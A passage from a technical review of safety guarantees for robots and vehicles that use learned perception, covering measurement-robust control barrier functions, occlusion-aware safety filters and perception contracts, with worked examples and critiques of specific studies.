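Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot that had to keep its tilt within limits. To estimate its position and tilt from a fixed virtual camera, they trained kernel ridge regression, a classical method rather than a neural network, on 800 labelled images. With ε set to 0.2, the robust filter kept the true state in the safe set, while an ordinary filter with the same starting point did not. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, so even in this simulation the assumed bound held only approximately. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid, which can be lower than the true maximum.

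*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports the first hardware test, which closely resembles the wall example. A real Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a wall of boxes, with h = 2 − x, so that it had to stay behind a line at two metres. A tracking camera estimated its position, and the researchers set ε to 0.4 m after comparing the estimates with motion-capture measurements. With the ordinary filter, the Segway's true position crossed the line while its estimated position stayed behind it. The robust filter kept both behind the line. However, the camera tracked only the Segway's own movement and the line was fixed in advance, so h would not have changed if someone had moved the boxes closer.

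### When one image does not determine the state

Dean and colleagues assume that a perfect decoder exists, a function that recovers the state exactly from a single image, and that the learned network approximates it. Many states cannot be recovered from a single image. A photograph of a car does not show whether it is parked or moving at 10 m/s. A decoder has to give the same estimate for both, so it is wrong by at least 5 m/s in one of the two cases, and more training data cannot reduce ε below that. Dean and colleagues leave such cases to future work with estimators that combine measurements over time.

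The model also treats the image as a fixed function of the state, but the same robot in front of the same wall captures different images at noon and at dusk. Unless the state includes light and weather, ε has to bound the perception error on the worst image that any of these conditions can produce.

### When no command satisfies the condition

Even with a correct bound, the program may have no solution. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) illustrates this with a system on a line that has to stay between −1 and 1 but drifts outwards (ẋ = x + u, where u is the command). Near either end, the command has to push the system back towards the middle. If the estimate is 0 and the error bound is large, the system could be near either end, so the command may have to push in both directions at once. With the paper's barrier h = 1 − x²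 and α(h) = h, no command satisfies the condition at all possible states once the bound exceeds about 0.58.

In a second example, Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional system with an error of up to 0.5 in each coordinate. The controller satisfied the exact condition whenever possible, but from several starting points the system still reached estimates for which no safe command existed. They add that, at this level of error, no measurement-robust barrier function can be constructed from the example's h, although h is a valid ordinary barrier function.

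The Lipschitz constants can also rule out safe commands. Suppose the robot in the wall example stands still at 0.20 m with a correct reading and ε = 0.15 m. The condition then requires u ≤ −0.05γ, so the robot has to back away. If it cannot reverse, the program has no solution, even though standing still is safe. Nanayakkara and colleagues use a condition that covers only the possible states inside the safe set, because a working filter never lets the true state leave that set. In the wall example, their condition lets the robot stay where it is.

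Dean and colleagues handle infeasibility by adding a penalised slack variable, as many ordinary filters do, but this gives up the guarantee. Nanayakkara and colleagues instead add a second barrier, which confines the system to states where the command affects h in a known direction. A strong enough command in that direction then works for every state the system might be in. Keeping the second barrier feasible may require a third, and so on, until the direction is known everywhere. This restores the guarantee on a smaller safe set. But their theory covers only a single command of unlimited strength, so it does not yet apply to a vehicle with limited braking force.

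### What a larger bound costs

A single error bound must cover the largest error that can occur anywhere. If a depth sensor has a range of 5 m and its error can reach 10% of the distance, that bound is 0.5 m. With it, the robot in the wall example stops 0.60 m from the wall when its reading is exact. The theorem also allows a bound that depends on the measurement. If ε shrinks in proportion to the measured distance, the same robot stops about 0.11 m from the wall. Much of the conservatism for depth noise therefore comes from using one bound for every distance, and engineers can reduce it by measuring how the error varies with distance. The same approach works for other errors only if engineers know what those errors vary with.

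*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) offers a construction for designers who have no bound on the error. It tightens the constraint by a term that does not contain ε. The original safe set remains invariant if the error is small. With a larger error, only an enlarged set is invariant, and calculating how much larger it is requires the bound. In the wall example, the added term amounts to a fixed extra margin, and the robot oversteps its line by whatever part of the error exceeds that margin.

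*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* tests several robust filters, though not Dean and colleagues' original one, as the error grows. A simulated quadrotor had to fly past an obstacle of 0.25 m radius, with 1,000 runs per setting. When position errors could reach 0.3 m, an ordinary filter had collisions or other safety violations in 17.7% of runs. A filter of the 2025 type had them in 3.8% or 15.5%, depending on how its extra term was tuned. A filter that required commands to be safe for every possible state had no violations, but it timed out in 2% of runs and took 45 milliseconds per step instead of half a millisecond. This last filter was also slow to reach the goal in a simpler planar task, because it could not settle on a side to pass when the obstacle's position was uncertain.

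The paper's own proposal takes the worst case over all possible states for the motion without a command, but uses the estimate for the effect of the command. This avoids the indecision and led to no violations in the simulations. However, it replaces the advance guarantee with a check on each command after the solver has chosen it. A faster version uses a neural network instead of the worst-case calculation and has no guarantee. On a real four-legged robot, this version was safe in all 10 trials and an ordinary filter in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experimenters had also set the error bound to cover a position bias they had introduced themselves.

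Another way to avoid a fixed bound is to describe the error by a probability distribution. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) represents the system's possible states by a Gaussian distribution, called a belief, and uses a filter on that belief to limit the risk of crossing a boundary. It models measurement noise as growing in proportion to the measured quantity. In simulations of a vehicle on a winding path, about 14% of runs failed when the estimator assumed constant noise, and none failed when it used the new model. The simulations used no camera, and their noise followed the new model exactly, including a 10% average bias that the older estimator ignored. The result shows that a wrong noise model can be dangerous, but it does not show that the new model describes the errors of a real perception network.

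### Widening the bound on unfamiliar inputs

Measured bounds and noise models may not hold outside the conditions in which they were measured. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) addresses such out-of-distribution inputs. It keeps Dean and colleagues' constraint but recomputes ε for every input, as a constant times the network's uncertainty score. The constant is the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty score found on familiar data with known answers.

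The first of the two scores tested, Deep Ensemble, trains five copies of the network from different random starting points and measures how much their outputs disagree. The second, SCOD, needs only one network and compares its sensitivity at the new input with its sensitivity on the training data. In the main test, a simulated model car had to drive round an obstacle using laser scans. The network was trained on circles of up to 0.5 m radius and then tested on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. Each column covers 1,000 runs.

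| Outcome | Ordinary filter, familiar shapes | Ordinary filter, new shapes | SCOD, new shapes | Deep Ensemble, new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Deadlocked | 0% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 0% | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |

Both adaptive filters prevented every collision, but Deep Ensemble's scores rose so steeply on the new shapes that the car got stuck in two thirds of its runs. SCOD had better results, but its margins often failed to cover the actual errors. The true distance lay within the margin in only 21% of time steps, and the true angle in 54%. The premise of the theorem was therefore false most of the time, so something else must have kept the car safe. The barrier itself may have done so, because it prevents the car from pointing at the obstacle even from far away. It may also have helped that the filter received the obstacle's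 true radius.

The calibration also raises doubt. Before computing the constant, Yun and Azizan discard examples with unusually high or low uncertainty scores. These include cases in which the network was confident and wrong, which a safety margin should cover. The filter's usefulness depends on this step. Without it, the share of SCOD runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%.

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera was trained on a sphere in clear view and then tested on a cube in dense fog. The ordinary filter's collision rate, measured over 100 trials, rose from 2% to 97%, while both adaptive filters had no collisions. The task had no goal to reach, so a robot that stopped would also have succeeded. Yun and Azizan describe their results as empirical assurances, since no theorem shows that an uncertainty score rises as fast as the error on inputs unlike the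 calibration data.

### Errors in the number of objects

In all these experiments, the state includes the obstacle from the start. Yun and Azizan's network, for instance, always outputs one distance and one angle, because every scene contains one obstacle. The error x̂ − x is a difference between two lists of equal length. If perception misses a pedestrian, the true list has entries for the pedestrian's position and the estimated list has none, so the error is undefined. A phantom object causes the reverse mismatch. A proof that covers missed objects must also treat the number of objects as uncertain.

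Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, do this. A random finite set is a set in which both the number of members and their positions are random. A tracking algorithm, the probability hypothesis density filter, maintains a density over space whose integral over any region is the expected number of objects there. If the objects follow a Poisson process, the probability that a region F is empty is e^(−Λ), where Λ is the expected number in F. Let F be the region where an object would be too close to the robot. Keeping the risk below a level τ then means

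Λ ≤ ln(1/(1 − τ))

For τ = 5%, the expected number of objects in the danger region F must not exceed 0.051. The tracker represents the density by thousands of weighted particles, so the rule becomes a limit on how many particles may lie in F. With four expected objects and 3,000 particles, the limit is 38. Han and colleagues set aside the permitted number of particles, build a barrier function from the rest, and enforce it with a quadratic program.

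Trackers of this kind can allow for misses and false alarms. In the standard update, a frame without a detection multiplies an object's weight by the assumed probability of a miss. If that probability is 10%, one missed frame leaves an expected count of 0.1, which still blocks the robot at the 5% risk level, but a second reduces it to 0.01 and the robot is no longer blocked. This calculation assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. A network that fails to recognise a person in unusual clothing may fail in every frame, in which case the tracker soon treats the space as empty.

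The guarantee is stated in terms of the tracker's distribution, and it assumes that this distribution is correct, that the objects are independent and that the robot's state is known. In the obstacle-avoidance tests, Han and colleagues treat every point in a depth scan as a separate object, but points on the same surface are not independent.

Their invariance theorem also covers only the time between measurements. When a new measurement arrives, the expected count can jump. To allow for this, they run the filter at a stricter risk level, for example 1% instead of 5%, which permits a jump of about 0.04. An object that comes into view inside the danger region adds roughly 1 to the count, which is well over that limit. Even after a permitted jump, the system would have to return to the stricter level before the next measurement, and the controller does not enforce this. On the real robot, an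 underwater vehicle with sonar, the constraint always had a slack variable, which allows it to be violated.

The method nevertheless worked well in simulation. One task was to keep four moving objects in view. Over 100 runs, the filter never lost an object from view at a 1% risk level, and it did so in five runs at 20%. A filter that reduced each cluster of particles to its average lost an object in 49 runs. In three obstacle-avoidance scenarios, the method led to collisions in at most 1% of runs, compared with 19% to 64% for a filter based on the distance to the nearest points. That comparison mainly shows the value of predicting motion, since the second filter ignored the obstacles' velocities. In both tasks, the simulator generated the measurements directly, so there was no neural network that could miss an object.

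The calculation omits any object that perception never detects. Han and colleagues' tracker creates new particles in response to measurements, so an object that produces no measurement gets no particles. It adds nothing to Λ, and if nothing else is near, the formula gives a 100% probability of safety. Han and colleagues leave the mismatch between the tracker's distribution and the true one to future work.

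## Proofs that allow for what the sensors cannot see

A robot can work out which regions its sensors cannot see, but not which objects it has missed. Engineers can therefore account for hidden regions in the proof by assuming that a person or vehicle is waiting at the edge of each one, about to come out at the highest speed they consider possible. The robot may then move only while it can still avoid that person or vehicle. The proof does not require a detector to find them in advance.

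### How fast a robot may approach a corner

Suppose a robot drives at speed v, and the nearest hidden point on its path is a distance s ahead. An agent comes out at that point and moves straight towards the robot at speed w. The robot takes a time τ to react and then brakes at a rate a. It covers vτ while reacting and v²/(2a) while braking. Braking takes v/a seconds, so the agent has covered w(τ + v/a) by the time the robot stands still. The robot stops before they meet if

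vτ + v²/(2a) + w(τ + v/a) ≤ s

With a = 4 m/s², τ = 0.2 s, w = 1.5 m/s and s = 3 m, the left side at 2 m/s is 0.4 + 0.5 + 1.05 = 1.95 m, so the robot is safe. At 3 m/s, it is 0.6 + 1.125 + 1.425 = 3.15 m, which exceeds s. The highest safe speed is about 2.9 m/s. If hidden agents could only stand still, the highest safe speed would rise to about 4.2 m/s.

The condition ensures only that the robot has stopped by the time the agent reaches it, a property roboticists call passive safety. That may be enough for a slow robot among pedestrians. In *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, Zhang and Fisac (2021) call passive safety a weak guarantee for cars, because other vehicles may be unable to avoid a car that has stopped in their way.

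A corner is dangerous because the robot's braking is limited and its reaction is delayed. With unlimited braking and no delay, the left side of the formula would be zero. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) proves safety for a filter that activates its constraint only when an obstacle is within sensing range. The proof puts no limit on the strength of the command, so it does not cover a robot that sees an obstacle too late to brake.

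### Predicting road users who may not exist

On a real road, the car's view has many edges, and hidden vehicles can turn and accelerate. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) compare the boundary of the car's view with a map of the lanes. They place one virtual vehicle on each stretch of boundary from which a vehicle with right of way could enter the car's path. Each virtual vehicle has a range of possible positions, headings and speeds (from zero to 110% of the speed limit). The software uses these ranges to calculate polygons that contain every place the vehicle could be during each future time interval.

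The car adopts a new plan only if the plan ends in a fail-safe manoeuvre that avoids all the polygons, such as braking to a stop. Otherwise it carries out the manoeuvre it verified in the previous planning cycle. A car that starts with a verified manoeuvre therefore always has one.

In a simulated T-junction, a container hid the main road until the car was about 2 m from it. A car that considered only visible vehicles approached at 9 m/s and braked too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted in time. When its prediction included the virtual vehicle, the car slowed down early and stopped to give way. If the road had been clear, it could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

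Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, added hidden pedestrians, cyclists and stationary obstacles. They also used traffic rules to shrink the predicted areas, such as the rule that a hidden oncoming vehicle may not turn left across a car that has right of way. In four test drives of 17 km each near Munich, their software predicted 163,715 detected and 211,863 hypothetical road users, counted over all planning cycles. The prediction ran fast enough and usually left the car room to move. The drives did not test whether a car can identify hidden regions, because the software used a fixed rectangular field of view without occlusions. The researchers calculated the safe trajectories afterwards because they did not have permission to let the software drive.

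A robot can also lose sight of an obstacle it has already detected. Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020), in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, calculate everywhere the obstacle could go after the last observation, and then all the states from which the robot could avoid those places without seeing the obstacle again. A robot that stays within these states, called the eyes-closed safety kernel, always has an escape manoeuvre. However, the robot has to detect the loss immediately, which Laine and colleagues leave to a separate anomaly detector, and the manoeuvre never starts if a network confidently but wrongly classifies the road as empty.

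### OcclusionCBF

Kim and colleagues built a safety filter on this kind of prediction. Their filter, OcclusionCBF, extends the backup control barrier function, which keeps the robot in states from which a fixed fallback rule can bring it to safety.

The software first predicts the space that hidden obstacles could occupy s seconds ahead. It draws a convex polygon around each hidden region and moves every side outwards by r + w·s, where w is the obstacles' assumed top speed. The margin r covers the sizes of the robot and the obstacle, uncertainty about their positions, and any extra clearance.

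The filter then simulates the backup manoeuvre from the robot's current state over a short horizon T. At each moment of the simulation, the robot must be outside the polygons as they will have grown by then. In the benchmark, the backup rule steers away from the nearest hidden regions.

A manoeuvre that is safe for two seconds could still lead into a dead end. The simulated path must therefore end in the terminal set, the states from which the backup rule can keep the robot clear of the growing polygons from then on. The recoverable set consists of the states whose simulated path is safe throughout and ends in the terminal set.

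To keep the robot in this set, the filter applies the barrier inequality to the simulated future. If c is the predicted clearance at some fixed future moment, the command must satisfy ċ ≥ −α(c). The filter imposes one such constraint for each hidden region at each moment up to T, plus one per region for the terminal set. All are linear in the command, so the filter still solves a quadratic program.

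The program has a solution at every state in the recoverable set, even with limited motors and brakes. If the robot follows the backup rule for a tenth of a second, the rest of its simulated path stays the same. The polygon for any given clock time also stays the same, because it grows by the same amount over that tenth of a second whether the time is predicted or has already passed. The clearances therefore do not shrink, and the backup command satisfies every constraint.

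The main theorem states that a robot that starts in the recoverable set never runs out of permitted commands and avoids every hidden-obstacle motion that the prediction covers. It rests on several conditions:

- Every hidden obstacle is inside one of the identified regions and moves no faster than the assumed limit.
- The designers have verified that the backup rule keeps the robot in the terminal set.
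- After each new observation, the robot's state lies in the newly calculated recoverable set.
- The filter enforces the constraints at every moment up to T.

The theorem assumes the condition on new observations without proving it. This matters because the hidden regions can change abruptly. For example, a passing van can hide space that was visible a moment earlier, and the new hidden region may begin right beside the robot. The last condition does not hold exactly in software, which checks it only at a finite number of moments. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that violations could occur between checks.

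### The benchmark and the blind crossing

Kim and colleagues simulated a robot that had to visit a series of points among moving obstacles. They tested a unicycle model, which has to turn before it can move sideways, and a double integrator, which has limited acceleration. Both had a top speed of 1 m/s, and the filter assumed the same limit for hidden obstacles. They ran 100 random scenarios for each model and obstacle density.

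OcclusionCBF had the highest success rate at every obstacle density among the methods that kept all their constraints strict. It succeeded in 86% of unicycle runs with 30 smaller moving obstacles and in 70% of double-integrator runs with 50 obstacles. It was also much faster than most of the predictive planners, which optimise a whole trajectory at each step. The ranges in the table cover the different densities.

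| Method | How it treats hidden obstacles | Unicycle, ms per step | Double integrator, ms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | Ignores them | 0.7–0.8 | 0.6–0.8 |
| OcclusionCBF | Checks a backup manoeuvre | 4.1–4.5 | 1.6–3.9 |
| Single-Hypothesis MPC | Plans around one combined risk region | 7.3–8.7 | 13.0–15.4 |
| Control-Tree MPC | Plans a branch for each hypothesis | 48.3–58.9 | 106.7–117.0 |
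| OACP | Plans an exploring path and a fallback together | 76.9–80.5 | 87.4–89.4 |
| OA-MPC | Plans around all reachable positions and ends in a stop | 69.2–117.5 | 93.8–186.9 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OA-MPC, which was designed for stationary occluders, while obstacles in the benchmark could move and hide one another.

Learned perception played no part in these failures, because every controller received the true position and velocity of each visible obstacle. In the densest scenes, 14% and 30% of OcclusionCBF's runs still ended in a collision or without a permitted command. The theorem rules out both outcomes for hidden obstacles, so in each failed run either one of the theorem's conditions did not hold or the failure involved a visible obstacle.

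The terminal set is one possible cause. The benchmark used a simplified version, which requires the simulated path to end outside the polygons, with an extra 0.5 m of clearance for the double integrator. The polygons grow at 1 m/s, as fast as the robot can travel, so a robot between two of them cannot stay clear of both for long. When Kim and colleagues allowed violations of the terminal constraint at a penalty, the double integrator succeeded more often in dense scenes, but this relaxed version has no guarantee.

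They also staged their blind-crossing scenario with two small wheeled robots and a wall. With the ordinary filter, one robot hit the other. With OcclusionCBF, the same robot steered away from the hidden region before the other appeared, then reached its goal. They do not say how often they repeated the test, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't give a failure rate.

### When caution stops the robot

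In the corner example, the permitted speed falls as the hidden point gets closer. At s = 0.3 m, the agent would cover the whole distance during the robot's reaction time, so the robot has to stand still. If the robot needs to go closer than that to see round the corner, it will wait indefinitely.

Zhang and Fisac found the same problem in driving simulations. Their baseline method kept the car out of every place that a hidden vehicle could reach within the planning horizon. At a T-junction partly hidden by parked trucks, the car always stopped and never entered. A hidden vehicle travelling at the junction's speed limit of 15 m/s could cover 45 m in the three-second horizon, so its possible positions soon blocked the way. On a two-way road, the car stayed behind a slow truck indefinitely.

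The baseline is too cautious because it ignores what the car will see later. Zhang and Fisac model the situation as a game between the car and a hidden pursuer. They calculate two sets. The first contains the places the pursuer could be at each moment without having come into view. The second, the danger zone, contains the positions and speeds from which the pursuer could force a collision even if the car saw it and reacted perfectly. They prove that the car can stay safe if and only if it has a collision-free path along which the two sets never overlap. On such a path, the car always sees the pursuer before a collision becomes unavoidable.

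This makes it worthwhile to move in ways that improve the view, which is known as active perception. In the simulation, the car dropped back from the truck, moved out to look ahead, and kept the option of returning to its lane. It overtook the truck in one test and abandoned the attempt in another, where the oncoming vehicle came into view earlier. The method plans this way for only one hidden agent at a time and treats any others as the baseline does.

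A car can also be less cautious if it remembers what it saw earlier. If it saw an empty lane just before a bus blocked the view, any vehicle now in that lane must have entered since then. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* uses successive observations in this way to narrow down the possible positions and speeds of hidden road users while keeping the safety guarantee.

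Some of the awkward behaviour comes from the task controller. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulates a car approaching a blind crest. An ordinary planner with a safety filter could stop the car just in time for a stationary vehicle behind the crest. If the road was clear, the car accelerated hard until the filter restricted it again. With a planner that accounted for the hidden region, the car slowed down earlier and the filter no longer had to intervene.

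### When the assumptions are wrong

Hidden agents may move faster than the proof allows. Koschi and Althoff assumed a top speed of 2 m/s for pedestrians, but their software had to raise this limit, to 3.4 m/s on average, in 5.8% of its 15,650 pedestrian predictions. They attribute most violations of their assumptions to measurement errors or an incomplete map, though some road users broke the rules. If an agent could emerge at 3.4 m/s in the corner example, the highest safe speed would fall from 2.9 to 1.8 m/s.

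They reply that absolute safety is impossible in traffic, so a car should at least guarantee that it does not cause an accident as long as others stay within stated legal limits. When a detected road user exceeds a limit, the software raises or removes that limit for that individual. It cannot do this for someone still hidden behind a corner, because it cannot measure their speed. Designers can assume a higher limit from the start, but the car will then be slower at every corner.

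A mistake about which space is visible is harder to guard against. Koschi and Althoff define the field of view as the area where the car is guaranteed to detect all other road users. OcclusionCBF receives its hidden regions from a separate perception module. Orzechowski and colleagues state that their method depends on reliable detection of obstacles and occluded areas. A proof about hidden space therefore assumes that perception misses nothing in visible space.

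Suppose the robot in the corner example travels at 2.9 m/s because the nearest hidden point is 3 m away. A pedestrian is standing in its path in plain view, but the robot's network does not detect them until it is 1.5 m away. The robot needs 1.6 m to stop, so it hits them at about 1 m/s. The tracker's memory can prolong the effect of such a miss. If an undetected pedestrian walks behind a parked van, the tracker may treat the space behind the van as empty.

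Designers can avoid some of these errors by calculating the visible region directly from range measurements. A laser beam that ends at a pedestrian does not mark the space behind them as free, whether or not a network recognises the pedestrian. This method does not help when a surface returns no reading and the software treats the missing reading as open space.

Zhang and Fisac's implementation assumes perfect perception, but they suggest extending their analysis to the sensor's limitations and failures. One way would be to treat all space as hidden except where the detector is known to be reliable. In the corner example, if reliable detection reached 1.5 m instead of 3 m, the highest safe speed would fall from 2.9 to 1.6 m/s. The designers would also need evidence of how reliable the detector is at each distance and in each kind of light, which assumptions about hidden agents cannot provide.

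## Perception contracts and how they are tested

To test whether a perception system is good enough, engineers need to know how much error the rest of the vehicle can tolerate, which depends on the situation. A car in the middle of its lane can safely misjudge its position by a metre, but the same error at the edge of the lane may take it off the road. A perception contract lists the tolerable estimates for each situation, which gives testers a definite standard.

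Formally, a contract is a map M that assigns a set of estimates M(x) to each true state x. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state x and every environmental condition under consideration, the perception system's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system stays safe even if perception returns the least favourable estimate in M(x) at every step.

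If both conditions hold, the real system is safe, because the proof covers every estimate the network produces. A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

Correctness involves only the controller, the vehicle's motion and the set M. Engineers can write all three as equations or code, so they can prove correctness with the tools they use for systems without neural networks. Conformance involves the camera and the network. To prove it, engineers would have to define mathematically which images a car can capture 40 cm from the lane centre, in any light and on any road surface, and nobody can do that. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, point out that a contract relates an estimate to the true state behind an image and not to the image's pixels, so tools that verify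 neural networks cannot check it. A proof becomes possible if a mathematical model replaces the camera, but it then covers only the images in the model. Engineers therefore test conformance on data by comparing the network's estimates with true states known from a simulator or from accurate extra sensors on a test vehicle.

Because of this division of labour, the correctness proof does not depend on the network's internals. When engineers retrain the network, the proof remains valid and they only have to repeat the conformance tests.

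### An example with a lane

Suppose a car's offset from the lane centre is x, and it must keep |x| ≤ 1. At each step the controller removes half of the offset it perceives. Perception reports x + e, where e is the error, so the new offset is

x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5(x − e)

The car stays in its lane if |x − e| ≤ 2, so the tolerable errors run from x − 2 to x + 2. This range is −2 to 2 at the centre (x = 0) and −1 to 3 at the right-hand edge (x = 1). There, an error of 3 makes the car overcorrect exactly to the left edge, while an error below −1 places its estimated position left of the centre, so it steers out of the lane.

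A uniform error bound must be safe at both edges, so it allows only |e| ≤ 1. A network that overstates the offset by 1.5 near the edges never takes the car out of its lane, yet it would violate that bound while satisfying the contract M(x) = [2x − 2, 2x + 2].

The gain depends on the controller. If the car removed the whole perceived offset in one step, its new offset would be −e and the tolerable errors would run from −1 to 1 everywhere, so the contract would be no better than a uniform bound. In this example, gentler steering makes the car more tolerant of perception errors.

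### Building contracts for lane keeping

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues built an early form of contract, which they called an approximate abstraction. They used a simulated electric car with LaneNet, a neural network that finds lane markings in camera images, and software that calculates the car's offset and heading from those markings. They divided the possible offsets and headings into a grid and constructed the abstraction, M, separately for each cell.

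A linear regression of the estimates on the true values first captured any consistent bias. A solver then searched for the unsafe estimate nearest to the regression value, where an unsafe estimate is one that would make the controller increase a combined measure of offset and heading error. M(x) is a disc centred on the regression value, with a radius slightly less than the distance to that unsafe estimate. The contract is therefore correct by construction, and only conformance remains to be measured.

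Hsieh and colleagues tested at least 300 simulated images per cell and recorded the share of estimates that fell inside the disc. On the finest grid, of 160 cells, several cells exceeded 90%. Conformance was worst around the lane centre, where the car is in the least danger. The rule there was too strict because it did not allow the combined error to grow, and almost any mistake increases an error that is already close to zero. The problem at the centre disappeared when they required only that the combined error stay below a fixed limit. Conformance remained poor in cells where the car was at real risk because it was near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards.

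Discs leave out many harmless errors. At the edge of the lane in the example above, an interval centred on zero could cover only −1 to 1, although errors up to 3 are safe. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) instead uses decision trees, which can describe irregular sets through a series of yes-or-no tests on the true state and the estimate.

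The method starts with pairs that are known to be safe, each consisting of a true state and the estimate the network produced for it. A learning algorithm proposes a tree that accepts all of these pairs. A solver then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would let the car break its safety rule. Any such pair goes back to the learning algorithm as a counterexample, and the loop continues until the solver finds no more.

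One of the resulting contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and pointing slightly back towards it. Its main branch limits how far perception may understate the correction the car needs, but sets no limit on overstating it. For example, a heading error that understates the correction must be less than 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. The lane example has the same kind of asymmetry.

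Astorga and colleagues divided the car's states into 40 regions and used about 24,000 labelled images. They found a contract for every region when the car's speed could be anywhere between 2.5 and 3 m/s. But in ten regions, the network had produced some unsafe estimates, which no correct contract can include. The contracts for those regions are therefore requirements that the existing network does not meet.

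Astorga and colleagues compared the trees with the earlier discs at a fixed speed. On average, the discs covered 95% of the training estimates in regions where all of them were safe, but only 51% of the safe estimates in other regions. The trees covered nearly all the safe estimates in both cases, but took about 95 seconds per region, compared with five for the discs. The method found no tree for two or seven of the 40 regions, depending on the variables it used. The correctness proofs also have a small gap. Rounding errors sometimes led the solver to return only false counterexamples. The researchers accepted the contract in those cases, but acknowledge that this is not technically a proof.

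Checking estimates against a contract can reveal errors that a test drive would miss. In one simulated scene, LaneNet detected only two lanes on a three-lane road, so the car's estimate of its position was wrong. The car would have broken its safety rule at higher speed but not at low speed, so a tester who watched only its movements at low speed would have seen nothing wrong. The contract covers all permitted speeds, so the estimate fails the check at any of them.

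### Finding the conditions in which a system is safe

The lane-keeping studies fixed the lighting and road types in advance, but Li and colleagues developed an algorithm that searches for suitable conditions. In their main case, a simulated aircraft uses a camera to approach a runway from 2.3 km away. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point.

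The algorithm begins with a wide range of lighting and fits a contract that covers a chosen share of the sampled estimates, here at least 90%. It then calculates a region that contains every path the aircraft could take if its perception estimates stayed within the contract. If the region stays inside the boxes, the algorithm stops. If part of the region leaves them, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions, drops lighting conditions in which the estimates are poor, and fits a new contract. If the region ever lies completely outside a box, the algorithm reports a counterexample. Hsieh and colleagues guaranteed correctness first and then measured conformance, whereas here the designers choose the level of conformance and the algorithm drops lighting conditions until it can prove correctness.

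After 12 rounds, the algorithm had removed much of the range of very dim and very bright conditions. It had also removed a region of nearly normal brightness where the sun was at about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway. Glare from the low sun washed out the runway there, so the network could not find the key points. With the sun in the same position but less ambient light, the system worked because the sun made up for the dimness. Engineers who tested only the extremes of each variable could easily have missed the glare.

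In the second case, a simulated drone flew through a series of gates in fog and poor light. Its perception was less consistent, so Li and colleagues aimed for only 70% conformance. They then simulated runs inside and outside the conditions the algorithm had accepted.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone and gates |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance on the sampled images | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during runs in accepted conditions | 98.6% | 93.6% |
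| Safe runs in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in other conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The algorithm clearly separated good conditions from bad ones, but the safety proof assumes that every estimate conforms to the contract, and in both cases some did not. During the 30 landings, an average of about 14 estimates per landing fell outside the contract. One aircraft left the region that the algorithm had calculated, though it stayed inside the boxes. The landings were probably still safe because a few bad estimates among a thousand have little effect on an aircraft's path, but the theorem does not cover that. Without the theorem, 30 safe landings are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 10%.

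*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) requires the aircraft to converge on its intended path as well as stay within limits. A Lyapunov function V measures how far the aircraft is from that path. Correctness here means that V decreases for every estimate in M(x), except in a small target region where the aircraft is within 3.6 m of the path. Software divides the states into small cells and calculates an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each. If V might not decrease somewhere outside the target region, the algorithm narrows the environmental conditions and fits a new contract.

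The remaining conditions form an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. Li and colleagues found such domains for simulated images and for Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying brightness and snow cover. Each domain has only two variables, so it does not account for a wet runway or a dirty lens. The aircraft must also recognise when it is leaving the domain. Mitra and colleagues note that a vehicle cannot measure every variable that defines its domain, and describe a method that learns to predict departures from the domain using the variables the vehicle can measure.

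Most of this work comes from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois. In January 2024, Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported that Boeing planned to test the approach on an experimental aircraft that year. The article also credits the group with proving lane tracking and automated landing safe, but the proofs assume that perception conforms to the contract.

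### Working back from an estimate to the true state

It is tempting to use a contract as an alarm that goes off when an estimate falls outside M(x). But to look up M(x), the vehicle would need to know the true state x, and then it would not need the estimate. It can instead use the contract's preimage, the set of all true states for which the current estimate x̂ would be acceptable:

M⁻¹(x̂) = {x : x̂ ∈ M(x)}

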